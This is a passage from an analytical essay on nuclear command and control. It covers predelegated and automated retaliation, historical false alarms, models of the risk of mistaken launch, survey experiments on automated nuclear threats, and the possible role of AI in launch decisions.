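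In Frankel's design, satellites and sensors near the silos would report every launch to a control centre, where officials with authority to order a launch would decide whether it was legitimate. If it was not, they would send a random number by satellite to a receiver on the missile or its warhead. The receiver would trigger an explosion if the number matched its own. Frankel calculated that a satellite in high orbit would need a transmitter of no more than 12 watts.

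The country under threat would have to see that the danger had passed, or it might retaliate anyway. Frankel therefore thought disarming the warhead silently would not be enough, although it would be the cheapest method. A conventional explosion might also leave doubt, since someone could stage one without destroying the warhead. He considered detonating the warhead in space at a very low nuclear yield, because satellites could detect the X-rays.

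Frankel also answered the objection that an enemy might use the command. A 32-bit code has about 4.3 billion possible values, so if the receiver accepted only 100 attempts, an enemy would have about a one in 43 million chance of guessing it. When crews changed the codes, encryption with a random key would protect them from eavesdroppers. To make theft harder, officials could keep different codes in separate places or split each code between several centres.

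Frankel accepted that nobody could eliminate the risk of espionage. He quoted McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser: "The President would want to be told that there is no risk." To reduce the risk further, Frankel added a second code that would permanently switch off the receiver. Leaders could send this "disable code" once they had irrevocably decided on war, making a stolen destruct code useless. Sending it would also be a small act of commitment, because they could no longer stop the missile either.

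But someone has to be alive to send the disable code. Frankel suggested keeping it high in the chain of command even when lower commanders could launch, so that the centre could still destroy a missile fired by mistake. If an attack killed the senior leaders, the lower commanders could fire but could not switch off the receivers. The safeguard would therefore be weakest after such an attack, when the state would most need its remaining missiles to work.

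Retired submarine commanders objected that the device would make weapons more complicated and less reliable. They still preferred it to permissive action links, because it would not stop a captain from firing.

Under the proposal, leaders could also launch on a warning and then have about 20 more minutes to find out whether it was true. Frankel argued that this would make the threat to launch more believable, because an enemy would no longer assume that the president had too little time to decide. The threat would gain credibility from the leader's ability to back out, which is the reverse of how commitment works.

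A president who expected to be able to destroy missiles after launch might fire them too readily. Frankel thought this unlikely, given the previous forty years. But the other side would see the missiles coming and might respond before they exploded, so destroying them could come too late to prevent a war.

People have continued to propose the idea. Cole (2001) reported in *Strategic Weapons* that the former senator Sam Nunn wanted self-destruct devices on the missiles of all nuclear states, as a cheaper and more effective protection against accidental launches than missile defence. Allen and Levin want the United States to include an abort link in Sentinel, its replacement for the Minuteman. They argue that modern encryption has removed the old fear of sabotage, and that a missile could receive the signal during most of its flight, except when hot gas around the re-entering warhead blocks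 radio waves. One of their options, disarming the warhead without destroying it, would not resolve Frankel's concern about convincing the other side.

### North Korea's law on automatic strikes

In September 2022 North Korea published a law that looks much more like a commitment than the arrangements described so far, which were secret or served mainly to keep orders and weapons working.

Under the law, if an enemy attack endangers the system that commands North Korea's nuclear weapons, a nuclear strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately". This official English wording is quoted in a Reuters analysis carried by Lincoln Daily News, *Analysis-Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N.Korea nuclear law*. We Are The Mighty, a popular military website, quotes more of the clause, which lists "the starting point of provocation and the command" among the targets. The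 strike is to follow an "operation plan decided in advance", according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*. An analysis at 19FortyFive calls the clause the most important new declaration in the law.

The condition is broad. An attack only has to endanger the command system, not destroy it, and need not be nuclear. A conventional missile aimed at a bunker would probably qualify, and a cyberattack on the communications network might. The quoted text does not specify who would judge the danger or what evidence they would need.

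The clause also leaves open whether "automatically" means by machine or under a standing order. Another clause, quoted by TASS, requires the nuclear forces to obey the "monolithic command" of Kim Jong Un. The two clauses are compatible if Kim approves the plan beforehand and other people carry it out. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that the wording may mean a senior official would authorise strikes if Kim died. APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law* describes a new command organisation that helps Kim decide on nuclear use. According to Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*, Kim appoints its members, who assist him from the decision through to its execution.

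North Korea's parliament moved in the same direction when it revised the constitution in March 2026. Kwon (2026), in *North Korea adds territorial clause, expands nuclear powers*, reports that Article 89 now lets Kim delegate authority over nuclear use to the command organisation. The government put the full text online in November, and Reddy (2026), in *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers*, found that it confirmed earlier reports of Kim's stronger authority. The constitution had been offline since March 2024, according to Cole (2026) in *North Korea drops new constitution*.

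The clause on an automatic strike quoted in Financial Express' *What is North Korea's new Constitution amendment on 'automatic' nuclear response* comes from the nuclear policy law and closely matches the 2022 wording. Some news reports in May 2026 gave the impression that the constitution itself now required such a strike. The article links the reported change to the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026. The killing may have made delegation seem more urgent, but it cannot explain a clause that was already more than three years old.

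None of these accounts describes sensors that could trigger a launch, a command missile like Perimeter's, or a test of an automatic system. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, argues that recent exercises show skill in authenticating orders, which would matter little if the system were fully automatic. North Korea might be hiding such a system, but secrecy would weaken the threat in the law. The evidence fits predelegation better than automated retaliation.

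The law is still the clearest public commitment among these cases. North Korea announced it before any attack and aimed it at governments that might consider killing Kim. Andrei Lankov, a historian in Seoul, expects North Korean officers to carry out the retaliation because they would consider any attack a threat to their country's existence. But there is no proof that the law binds anyone. Kim can amend it or cancel the plan while he is alive, and foreign governments cannot inspect the plan. As with the Soviet automatic mode, this lack of proof matters less to an attacker planning to kill him.

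### Iran after the death of its supreme leader

The war that killed Khamenei was also a recent test of predelegated retaliation, though with conventional weapons. According to Bulin, the attack that killed him also killed about 40 senior military officials. Iranian forces then struck several Arab states, including Oman and Qatar, which had both mediated for Iran.

Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told Al Jazeera that military units were now independent and isolated, and were acting on general instructions given in advance (GZH, *Ministro do Irã diz que unidades do exército agem de forma independente*, 2026, from an Associated Press report). NOA's *Ministri i Jashtëm iranian* (2026) adds that he called the attack on Oman "not our choice", and that the authorities had told the forces to choose targets carefully.

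This is good evidence that Iran had delegated authority, but not that its leaders couldn't stop the attacks. If the leaders could tell the forces to take more care, they could presumably still reach at least some units. Araghchi also had a reason to play down the government's control, since he was trying to calm neighbours whom Iran had just attacked. No source shows that units failed to receive or ignored an order to stop.

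Central command had partly recovered by May. *Irans Supreme Leader briefs military chief on new guiding measures* (News, 2026) relays an Iranian report that the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, had met the head of the unified command and given him new instructions. In the June 2025 war, Israeli strikes killed Iran's top commanders but not Ali Khamenei, who appointed replacements within a day. There is no well-sourced case from either war in which surviving leaders tried and failed to halt predelegated retaliation.

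### The cases compared

| Case | Effect on the stopping points | Announced? | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower's predelegation | Senior commanders could decide to launch, or hold back | No | Speed and survival |
| Plan for a missing president, before October 1968 | A full response no longer needed a president's decision | No | Survival |
| Looking Glass | None removed; an airborne crew could send or carry out orders | Yes | Survival |
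| Emergency Rocket Communications System | None removed; crews could still refuse | Not as a threat | Survival |
| Letters of last resort | The prime minister decides in advance; the submarine's crew can refuse | Existence yes, contents no | Survival |
| Launch codes set to zeros (disputed) | One lock on unauthorised launch removed; crews could still refuse | No | Speed |
| Bombers | Recall after take-off kept | Yes | Time to decide |
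| Missiles without a destruct command | No way to stop them after launch | Yes | Survival against sabotage |
| North Korea's 2022 law | Officials apparently have orders to fire without a new decision by Kim | Yes | Belief |
| Iran's advance instructions, 2026 | Units could choose when and what to strike; leaders' power to halt them unclear | Only after attacks had begun | Survival |

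## What the human veto caught when warning systems failed

No state has fired nuclear missiles at another, so nobody has seen how crews and leaders behave during such an attack. The closest evidence comes from false alarms, when sensors or computers indicated an attack that was not happening and people had to decide whether to believe the warning.

For American officers this was routine work. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine missile display conferences in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980. These followed changes to the sensors or physical events they had detected, such as heat sources resembling a rocket motor. Over the same 18 months, officers also held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America, nearly two a week, with 78 of them in 1979. They resolved about 97 per cent of the 147 at this first stage.

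Each of the other four led to a threat assessment conference. On 3 October 1979 a falling rocket body appeared on radar as a submarine missile. This was the alarm that left Odom wondering how to use the remaining minutes. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that the Pentagon rang him at four in the morning. In March 1980 Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles in an exercise near the Kuril Islands, and the projected impact area of one looked unusual. The remaining two conferences dealt with the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980.

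The senators' figures probably understate the problem. They begin in 1979, so they omit an earlier seven-minute threat assessment conference. *Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978) describes this conference, which NORAD traced to a computer mistake. NORAD also kept no records of faults in its computers and communications before June 1980. Its spokesmen guessed that such faults produced false information two or three times a year.

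### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), test software that simulated an attack had somehow passed into the live warning display, and engineers could not reproduce the failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but officials had refused for lack of funds.

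Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* adds that Minuteman crews received preliminary launch warnings and bomber crews manned their aircraft.

It is less clear how far up the chain of command the alarm went. In Gates's memoir, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then rang again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling President Carter when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. But Gates was retelling someone else's story years later. NORAD's officers told Senator Hart that almost from the start they had seen a "very high probability" that the warning was false, and Hart wanted to know why nobody had informed the president or the secretary of defense. The National Security Archive suspects that officials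 hid the call to Brzezinski from reporters. Gates's account may also include details from the October alarm, when a call before dawn did reach Odom.

The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained privately to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried by press reports that top American leaders had not known about the warning at the time.

### June 1980: a faulty chip

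At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The command's officers called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, but they also sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared and then showed ICBMs. Soon afterwards the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

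Within minutes all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, and the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce and differed between command posts. The duty officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. A command aircraft in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat, because its crew was still following the procedure for such a conference.

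NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending the other command posts a message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip had replaced some of the zeros with twos. Nobody at NORAD could see what the equipment was sending, so its officers knew only that their own screens were clear. The fault returned on 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and some bomber crews started their engines again. In the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), an official told Brzezinski that this alarm had not reached a threat assessment conference.

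Engineers changed the format of the test message and gave NORAD a display of what it was transmitting. The Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should check NORAD's data against the direct sensor feed before alerting the bombers. Defense Secretary Harold Brown warned Carter to expect another false alert someday but assured him that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irretrievable action.

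Hart and Goldwater agreed that the country had not been close to nuclear war. Sagan was less confident, and argued that officials might have gone further if the alarm had coincided with a crisis or with real Soviet missile tests. The senators also asked whether officers who had just dismissed a stream of nonsensical warnings would have recognised a real attack that followed.

### September 1983: Petrov and the officers above him

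On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite appeared to detect one American missile launch and then, a few minutes later, several more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the officer on duty at the satellite command centre. His crew found no fault in the equipment or the software, but they could not see any launches in the satellite picture. Petrov reported that the alarm was false.

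Petrov later said that a surprise attack had seemed unlikely even at a tense time, and that a real one would have involved more than a handful of missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, which had entered service only nine months earlier and was known for false alarms. A commission later found that the system's software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) gives the familiar version, in which only a doubting duty officer, Petrov, stopped the Soviet Union from launching its missiles. Podvig considers the danger "somewhat exaggerated". Petrov could not have kept the warning to himself, because the system appears to have sent it automatically up the chain to the General Staff. Officers there received alarms fairly regularly and would probably have recognised this one as false even without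 his report. Podvig finds no evidence that they considered acting on it. If they had, the most serious step open to them was the preliminary command, not a launch order.

Podvig acknowledges that almost no documents on Soviet accidents are available, so the lack of evidence about the General Staff's intentions proves little. An earlier alarm is better evidence for his view. On 13 January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran its computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. The computer reported a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. The command centre of the early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the missiles were supposed to hit, and nobody began the retaliation procedure.

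Petrov's report probably shortened the alarm rather than preventing a war by itself. But autumn 1983 was a much more dangerous time for a mistake than January 1978, and the military leadership took this alarm seriously enough to have the commission report to the defence minister. Soviet procedure was to wait for explosions before firing, so the false alarm could have led to war only if there had been a second error or if leaders had chosen to fire on sensor data alone.

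### January 1995: a research rocket

On 25 January 1995 scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It was much larger than the rockets usually launched there, and it climbed to about 1,500 kilometres in view of a Russian warning radar. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had probably not reached the radar's operators. By all indications the warning system raised an alarm, and word of the launch reached a command centre in Moscow.

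The next day President Boris Yeltsin said that he had used his nuclear suitcase to talk to military leaders during the incident. Podvig doubts it. No knowledgeable source without an interest in the story has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals that day, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the suitcase to Yeltsin a day later. Even if he did use it, the standard procedure would have allowed him to send only the preliminary command, and no account claims that he sent it.

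It isn't known who dismissed the alarm. The radar had correctly tracked a real rocket, so operators would have found no technical fault, and they needed to know what the rocket was for.

### What a machine would have done

A machine in place of the people might have launched in response to these alarms, depending on its conditions for firing. The table applies three possible rules to each case.

| Alarm | Fires on one source of warning | Fires only if satellites and radars agree | Fires only after nuclear explosions |
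|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Yes | Only if it took the data from NORAD's computers instead of directly from the sensors | No |
| June 1980 | Yes | Only if it relied on NORAD's messages | No |
| September 1983 | Yes | No | No |
| January 1995 | Yes, if one missile was enough | No | No |

A well-chosen rule could therefore have done much of what people did. In June 1980, officers compared NORAD's messages with the direct feed from the sensors, and a computer could have made the same comparison. But stricter rules can block retaliation for a real attack. Russian satellites in the 1990s could not detect launches from submarines, so a rule that required detection by both satellites and radars would have prevented a response to the research rocket, but also to a real submarine attack.

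Someone also has to think of the rule beforehand. Requiring two kinds of sensor to agree screens out errors in either one, but not errors that enter further along. Barrett's RAND paper, *False Alarms, True Dangers*, gives the 1980 chip failure as an example. Neither the designers nor the officers had foreseen that a message for testing the lines could turn into a warning, but the officers could still see that the numbers made no sense.

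People also respond differently to the same order. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces an order to go on combat alert. According to Podvig, one obeyed and all the others recognised the mistake. Thirty identical machines would probably all have obeyed. The case suggests that requiring many people to agree is a good safeguard, but that it is dangerous if a single centre can bypass it.

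### Putting a number on the risk

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, tried to estimate how often a false alarm might lead the United States or Russia to launch. They combined fault trees with Poisson processes. A fault tree works back from the disaster to the events that could cause it, either alone or in combination. In a Poisson process, events occur independently and at a steady average rate.

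Barrett's later paper for RAND sets out a similar tree without probabilities. It sorts alarms into low, middle and high levels, which roughly match the three American conferences. In calm periods, a mistaken launch requires a mid-level false alarm, officers who promote it to the high level, and leaders who respond by firing. In a crisis, some low-level alarms count as well, because officers may not be able to resolve them before the leaders have to decide. The rate of mistaken launches during a crisis is then

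(M + uL) × h × d.

M and L are the rates of mid-level and low-level false alarms, and u is the share of low-level alarms that officers cannot resolve in time. The chance that officers promote an alarm to the high level is h, and the chance that leaders then launch is d.

The senators' counts work out to about 98 possible-threat display conferences and 2.7 threat assessment conferences a year. At those rates, a 30-day crisis would bring about eight low-level alarms and 0.22 mid-level ones. If u, the share of low-level alarms that officers fail to resolve in time, were 5 per cent (an invented figure), the expected number of serious alarms would rise from 0.22 to 0.62. Shortening the decision time could therefore nearly triple the number of serious alarms, even if the sensors stayed just as reliable.

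The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which produced the 2013 study, reports that the modelled risk fell when the two countries could better tell a real submarine attack from a false alarm, and when they lowered their alert levels for part of the time. The institute did not recommend either measure, because the effects on other risks, including deliberate nuclear war, still needed study.

The model's weakest inputs are h and d. When the senators reported, American officers had never held a missile attack conference, so there were no cases from which to estimate how leaders respond to one. In the *Appendix and Supplement* (2013), Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that public data on the lower-level alarms are limited, and they assume that procedures had stayed the same for 37 years. The absence of any launch in that time does not rule out a high annual risk. If the risk had been 8 per cent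 a year, there would still have been about a one in twenty chance of no launch in 37 years.

The assumption that false alarms are independent is also doubtful, since the alarms of 3 and 6 June 1980 came from the same chip. Officers may learn to distrust the system when faults cluster like this, but the faults may also come during a crisis, when it is hardest to act on that distrust.

### What removing the veto would cost

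Barrett drew a separate fault tree for Perimeter. Once leaders have switched the system on in a crisis, a mistaken launch requires both false signs of attack and an operator who lets it proceed. The false signs could come from a terrorist's nuclear weapon or a large meteoroid exploding near Moscow. Asteroids explode in the atmosphere with the energy of at least 20 kilotons of TNT about once a year worldwide. When a smaller one exploded over the Pacific in October 1990, American satellites registered it as a possible nuclear event, and the Defense Department took months to establish what it was.

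Removing the operator from this tree means setting the last probability to one. Some invented figures show what that could cost. Suppose false signs of attack satisfy a retaliation system's conditions with a chance of 2 per cent in any year. Over 40 years, the chance of at least one such trigger is

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55 per cent.

If people stop 95 per cent of false triggers, the yearly chance of a mistaken launch falls to 0.1 per cent and the chance over 40 years to about 4 per cent.

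A state might accept the higher risk of war by mistake if the machine deterred enough attacks. In this example, removing people adds 1.9 percentage points to that yearly risk. If a war by mistake is as bad as a war after a deliberate attack, the machine is worthwhile only if it lowers the yearly chance of a deliberate attack by more than 1.9 points. It cannot do so if that chance was already below 1.9%, and it adds nothing against an attacker who is already deterred by the likelihood that human crews would retaliate.

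The benefit of the veto depends heavily on the assumption that people stop 95 per cent of false triggers, which the historical record cannot confirm. Suppose half of the false triggers look like nonsense, as in June 1980, and people stop 99.9 per cent of them. The other half look like a real attack, as in November 1979, and people stop only 50 per cent. People then stop about 75 per cent overall, and the chance of a mistaken launch over 40 years is 18 per cent. That is still much lower than the 55 per cent without a veto, but nearly all the remaining danger comes from the convincing alarms.

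### When operators believe the machine

A more reliable warning system produces fewer false alarms, but its operators may be more likely to believe the ones it does produce. In his 2006 study of accidental launch, Podvig argued that this could make a mistaken launch more likely in the United States than in Russia, even though the American system made fewer serious errors. In another invented example, an unreliable system gives ten serious false alarms a year, and its operators and leaders act on one in a thousand. A better system gives one a year, but its operators and leaders act on one in fifty. The better system would cause mistaken launches twice as often.

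Podvig therefore opposed American help to repair Russia's warning system, which had decayed after the Soviet collapse. A sudden upgrade might raise operators' confidence more than it improved the equipment. Barrett recommended helping because he thought a degraded system would lead to more misperceptions, and that better coverage could reassure Russian leaders that no attack was under way. They disagree mainly about whether Russian leaders would act on a warning. Repairs would bring little benefit and some risk of misplaced trust if those leaders intended to wait for explosions, but leaving them with poor information would be dangerous if they might fire on warning in a crisis.

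Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's output over other evidence, or to stop looking for other evidence. It can lead an operator to act on a false signal, or to miss a real problem because no alarm has sounded. People are more prone to it when they have little time and the system has usually been right, because they check less once they have learned that checking rarely changes the answer.

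During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the Tornado had not answered the electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft. The battery's operators could have held their fire, but they launched because they believed a missile was coming straight at them.

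Automation bias was probably only part of the cause. A British military inquiry criticised the computer's broad criteria for identifying such missiles, and found that the operators' training had not focused on recognising false alarms. The battery had not yet received some of its communications equipment, which made it harder to check with other units. Waiting would also have seemed likely to get the operators killed, whereas the American officers in June 1980 could start bomber engines as a precaution and keep asking questions.

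A crew in Perimeter's bunker might have even less information. In one of Barrett's scenarios, terrorists set off a nuclear weapon near Moscow during a crisis with the United States. The officer on duty feels the explosion, finds that the links to headquarters are down, and reads on the console that all the signs of an attack are present. He can refuse to launch, but he has about an hour to decide and cannot find out who set off the bomb.

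## Whether automated nuclear threats are more convincing, and what AI changes

A state that removes the human veto from a nuclear system accepts a higher risk of war by mistake. It could hope to benefit only if other states found a machine's threat more convincing than a leader's or a crew's. No government is known to have used a working automated launch system to threaten a rival in a crisis. The most direct evidence comes from three survey experiments that Schwartz and Horowitz ran in Britain.

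### A threat over Estonia, from Putin or from a computer

The respondents read about a crisis set in 2030. Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, which has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to help defend. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

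In the first study, about half the respondents read that Putin would make the final decision. The others read that a computer would make it, and that Russian AI systems would launch automatically if early-warning sensors detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Everyone then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this line, and the chance that it would use one by mistake if NATO held back. They also rated their support for Britain helping to cross the line.

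For the second study, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real automated system might include an override. In the third, Members of Parliament (MPs) read both threats in random order because the sample was too small to split into groups. The table shows how the automated threat compared with the one Putin controlled.

| | Study 1: 800 adults, September 2023 | Study 2: about 1,060 adults, February 2024 | Study 3: 117 MPs, October 2024 |
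|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Willingness to cross the line | Lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of use by mistake if NATO holds back | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first study, the share of people who strongly opposed crossing the line rose from 10.9 per cent to 20 per cent when a computer was in charge. Overall support for crossing it was between 42 and 47 per cent in both groups, so automation may have hardened opposition more than it increased support. In the second study, the public again found the automated threat more believable, even with the weaker wording. The effect on backing down was in the same direction but too imprecise to distinguish from chance.

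The MPs showed the opposite pattern. They were less willing to cross the line when a computer was in charge, but they thought the two threats were equally likely to be carried out, at about 39 per cent. Only the first study found both effects.

### Why MPs gave way to a threat they found no more believable

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the computer because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with it. This greater doubt may have made caution more attractive, since backing down does limited harm while a nuclear war could do almost unlimited harm. This assumes that MPs gave extra weight to the worst case, because extra doubt alone does not change an average estimate.

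The other explanation is political. An MP might find it easier to justify abandoning Estonia by pointing to an unprecedented machine than to a familiar kind of threat from Putin. The survey's questions cannot separate these explanations. The gap could also be due to chance, since nine points among 117 MPs is about ten people.

The estimates of accidental use make the result more puzzling. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier and longer version of the paper, gives the MPs' figures. With Putin in charge, the MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 38.5 per cent if NATO crossed the line and 26.3 per cent if it held back. With the computer in charge, the figures were 39.1 and 28.2 per cent. Crossing the line raised their estimate by about 12 percentage points in the first case and 11 in the second. In the first public study, automation raised both estimates by similar amounts.

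On these figures, the computer made the crisis more dangerous but gave NATO no more reason to back down. Respondents may not have compared the two risks in this way, and may have had a different time period in mind for each. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that fear of an accident could help the state making the threat, because brinkmanship works by creating risk. But a risk of accidents that continues after NATO backs down, unlike the risk from Schelling's roulette wheel, gives NATO no reason to back down.

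The longer version of the paper also compares the nuclear threats with a vaguer warning from Putin, which respondents read first and which did not mention nuclear weapons. In the first study, 35 per cent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored this warning. After an explicit nuclear threat of either kind, 56 per cent thought so. Among MPs, an explicit threat that left the decision to Putin increased opposition to crossing the line by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, and automating it added 0.18. The explicit threat without automation therefore produced about two-thirds of the total effect.

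Automation did have few political drawbacks in the survey. Schwartz and Horowitz expected it to make the public more afraid of Russia, more willing to pay for defence and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons, but found no significant difference on any of these. Any explicit nuclear threat had already moved opinion so far in that direction that it had little room to move further.

### The doubt that the experiments left out

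The main limitation of the experiments is that respondents did not have to decide whether the automated launch system was real. Both groups read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order to his armed forces. The group that read about the automated threat was also told that the agencies had confirmed the system was on. Schwartz and Horowitz included these confirmations to compare the two threats in their strongest forms.

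A real government would seldom be so sure that the system was on. If the effect on the public shrank in proportion to belief, people who thought there was a one in four chance that it was on would raise their estimate of nuclear use by about 3 points instead of 12.3.

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an article for a wider audience, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that a claim of automation can work even if it is not fully believed, because a reasonable chance that it is true might worry a government enough to consider backing down. This is plausible, but the experiments do not test it, because they never varied how sure respondents could be that the claim was true. In the same article, Schwartz and Horowitz describe the changes in attitude as "meaningful but modest" and acknowledge that many MPs and members of the public did not change their views.

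The choice of threat also limits how far the results apply to systems such as Perimeter. The threat in the survey protected a conquest and could be triggered by a NATO air strike in Estonia. Perimeter backed a much more believable threat, to retaliate for a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union itself. Schwartz and Horowitz leave open for later research whether automation adds anything to that kind of deterrence.

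### Proving that a computer is in control

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, had already pointed out that a state would struggle to prove it had automated its forces, because automation consists of software, whose effects are hard to demonstrate before a crisis or war. They compared such a state to a driver in a game of chicken who tears out the steering wheel but cannot throw it out of the window. He can no longer swerve, but the other driver doesn't know that. The state would lose flexibility and make the crisis more dangerous without gaining the deterrence it wanted.

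To convince a rival, a state would have to show that its program can launch a missile and is running now, in the version the state has described. It would also have to show that nobody can override the program, cut its power or disconnect it from the missiles, and that all this will remain true for as long as the threat lasts.

A test launch could show that the program works. Publishing the source code would show what the program does, but not whether the computers in the bunker are running it. Schwartz and Horowitz think a state would be very unlikely to share its code anyway, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. The hardest thing to prove is that there is no override. Inspectors could read all the software and still miss a physical switch, and the state would hardly let them search its whole command system.

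A hidden override matters less to an attacker who plans to kill the leaders who could use it. But in the Estonian scenario, Putin is alive and in command. NATO would have to believe that he had turned the machine on and that he could not turn it off when the first aircraft took off. Automation could add the most credibility to threats that people would otherwise doubt, such as this one, but these threats are also the hardest to prove.

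States would also have a reason to lie. If automation makes a threat more convincing, a leader can claim to have automated and quietly keep control, which brings some of the benefit without the danger of a mistaken launch. Rivals would expect this and discount the claim. Suppose that of every 100 leaders in a given position, 10 would automate and announce it, and 45 of the other 90 would falsely announce the same thing. Hearing the announcement would then raise the chance that the system exists only from 10 to about 18 per cent.

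Several things could make the claim more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz expect rivals to take it more seriously from a leader who is losing a war and may gamble, or from an autocrat who does not trust the army. A public announcement puts the leader's reputation at stake, and a record of honest announcements would make the next one more credible. Private messages to the target government might also help. A state could also be deliberately vague and hope that uncertainty would be enough, which would spare it some of the embarrassment of being caught bluffing.

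Intelligence is probably the best evidence, because the state making the threat does not control all of it. Spies or intercepted messages might reveal that engineers had connected the system and that officers could no longer stop it. But a state that wants rivals to learn this can stage the evidence, and a state that keeps its secrets well will struggle to convince anyone. In the survey, a single sentence about the intelligence agencies removed this problem.

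### What AI adds to an old idea

Perimeter's designers did not need AI because fixed rules were enough for its sensors and communication checks. Horowitz and colleagues note that nuclear operations have used such rule-based programs for decades. These programs are fairly reliable in predictable settings but often perform badly in situations their designers did not foresee.

A machine-learning program instead finds its own patterns in the examples engineers train it on. There are no examples of a large nuclear attack, so engineers would have to use simulated ones, and nobody could be sure that a real attack would resemble them. Horowitz and colleagues also warn that an adversary can craft false data that a neural network will misidentify with high confidence. In 2019, they judged that these weaknesses made such tools too immature to run nuclear operations without human control. AI has advanced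 enormously since then, but there is still no data from a large nuclear attack to train it on.

A machine-learning system is also a poor way to commit to retaliation if nobody can say exactly what will trigger it. If even its owner cannot predict how it will respond to an unusual flight or a damaged radar, a rival cannot know what to avoid or be sure that restraint will keep it safe. A state that wanted to make a clear threat would therefore do better with a simple rule of the kind Soviet engineers could already write.

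Schwartz and Horowitz think that recent advances in AI could easily persuade a rival that automated launch is technically possible. But technical feasibility was not the main obstacle, since Surikov's team had designed an automatic trigger with the technology of its own time. A state would still have to convince its rivals that its leader had given up control.

AI may have a larger effect by making states feel less safe. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, describes a future in which AI helps an adversary track mobile missile launchers and submarines, the forces most likely to survive a first strike. A government that feared losing them might want to fire sooner, or to give a machine the authority to fire. Shanahan, a retired American general, thinks the danger would grow if the adversary had also automated its decisions or launch procedures.

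Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, doubts that this kind of tracking will be easy. An attacker would have to follow all of a country's mobile launchers at once, pass their positions to its weapons and hit them before they moved. Underwater drones tracking submarines would have little room for batteries and difficulty communicating through seawater. The Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, adds that AI can also help the side that is hiding, for instance by controlling decoys that imitate a submarine.

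Horowitz argues that a state's confidence in its second strike will largely decide how much risk it takes with AI. Leaders usually avoid limiting their options in a crisis, and armed forces want weapons that work and that they control. A state that trusts its submarines has little reason to set these concerns aside. A state that expects to lose its forces or its leaders in the first hour has more reason to do so, although Horowitz thinks that growing awareness of AI's flaws may deter even that state. Soviet leaders rejected the automatic trigger despite their fear of decapitation.

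AI can also influence a launch decision without having the authority to fire. The KGB developed a computer program called VRYAN to compare Soviet and American strength and warn when the United States was close to decisive superiority. According to Horowitz and colleagues, intelligence officers tended to submit information that matched what their leaders already believed. The program's output then reinforced those beliefs and contributed to Soviet fears in 1983 of an American attack.

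Shanahan worries about a modern version of this problem, in which analysts use AI to sort satellite images or summarise reports and their conclusions reach a president who does not know that a model shaped them. The president would keep the human veto but would base the decision on information nobody in the room could check. Shanahan therefore wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning.

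On the other hand, a program that recognised a real launch sooner could give leaders more time to think. Horowitz expects the balance between too much trust and too little to change as the technology matures. Officers may at first trust a new system more than it deserves because they are enthusiastic about it, and later distrust one that has become better than they realise.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

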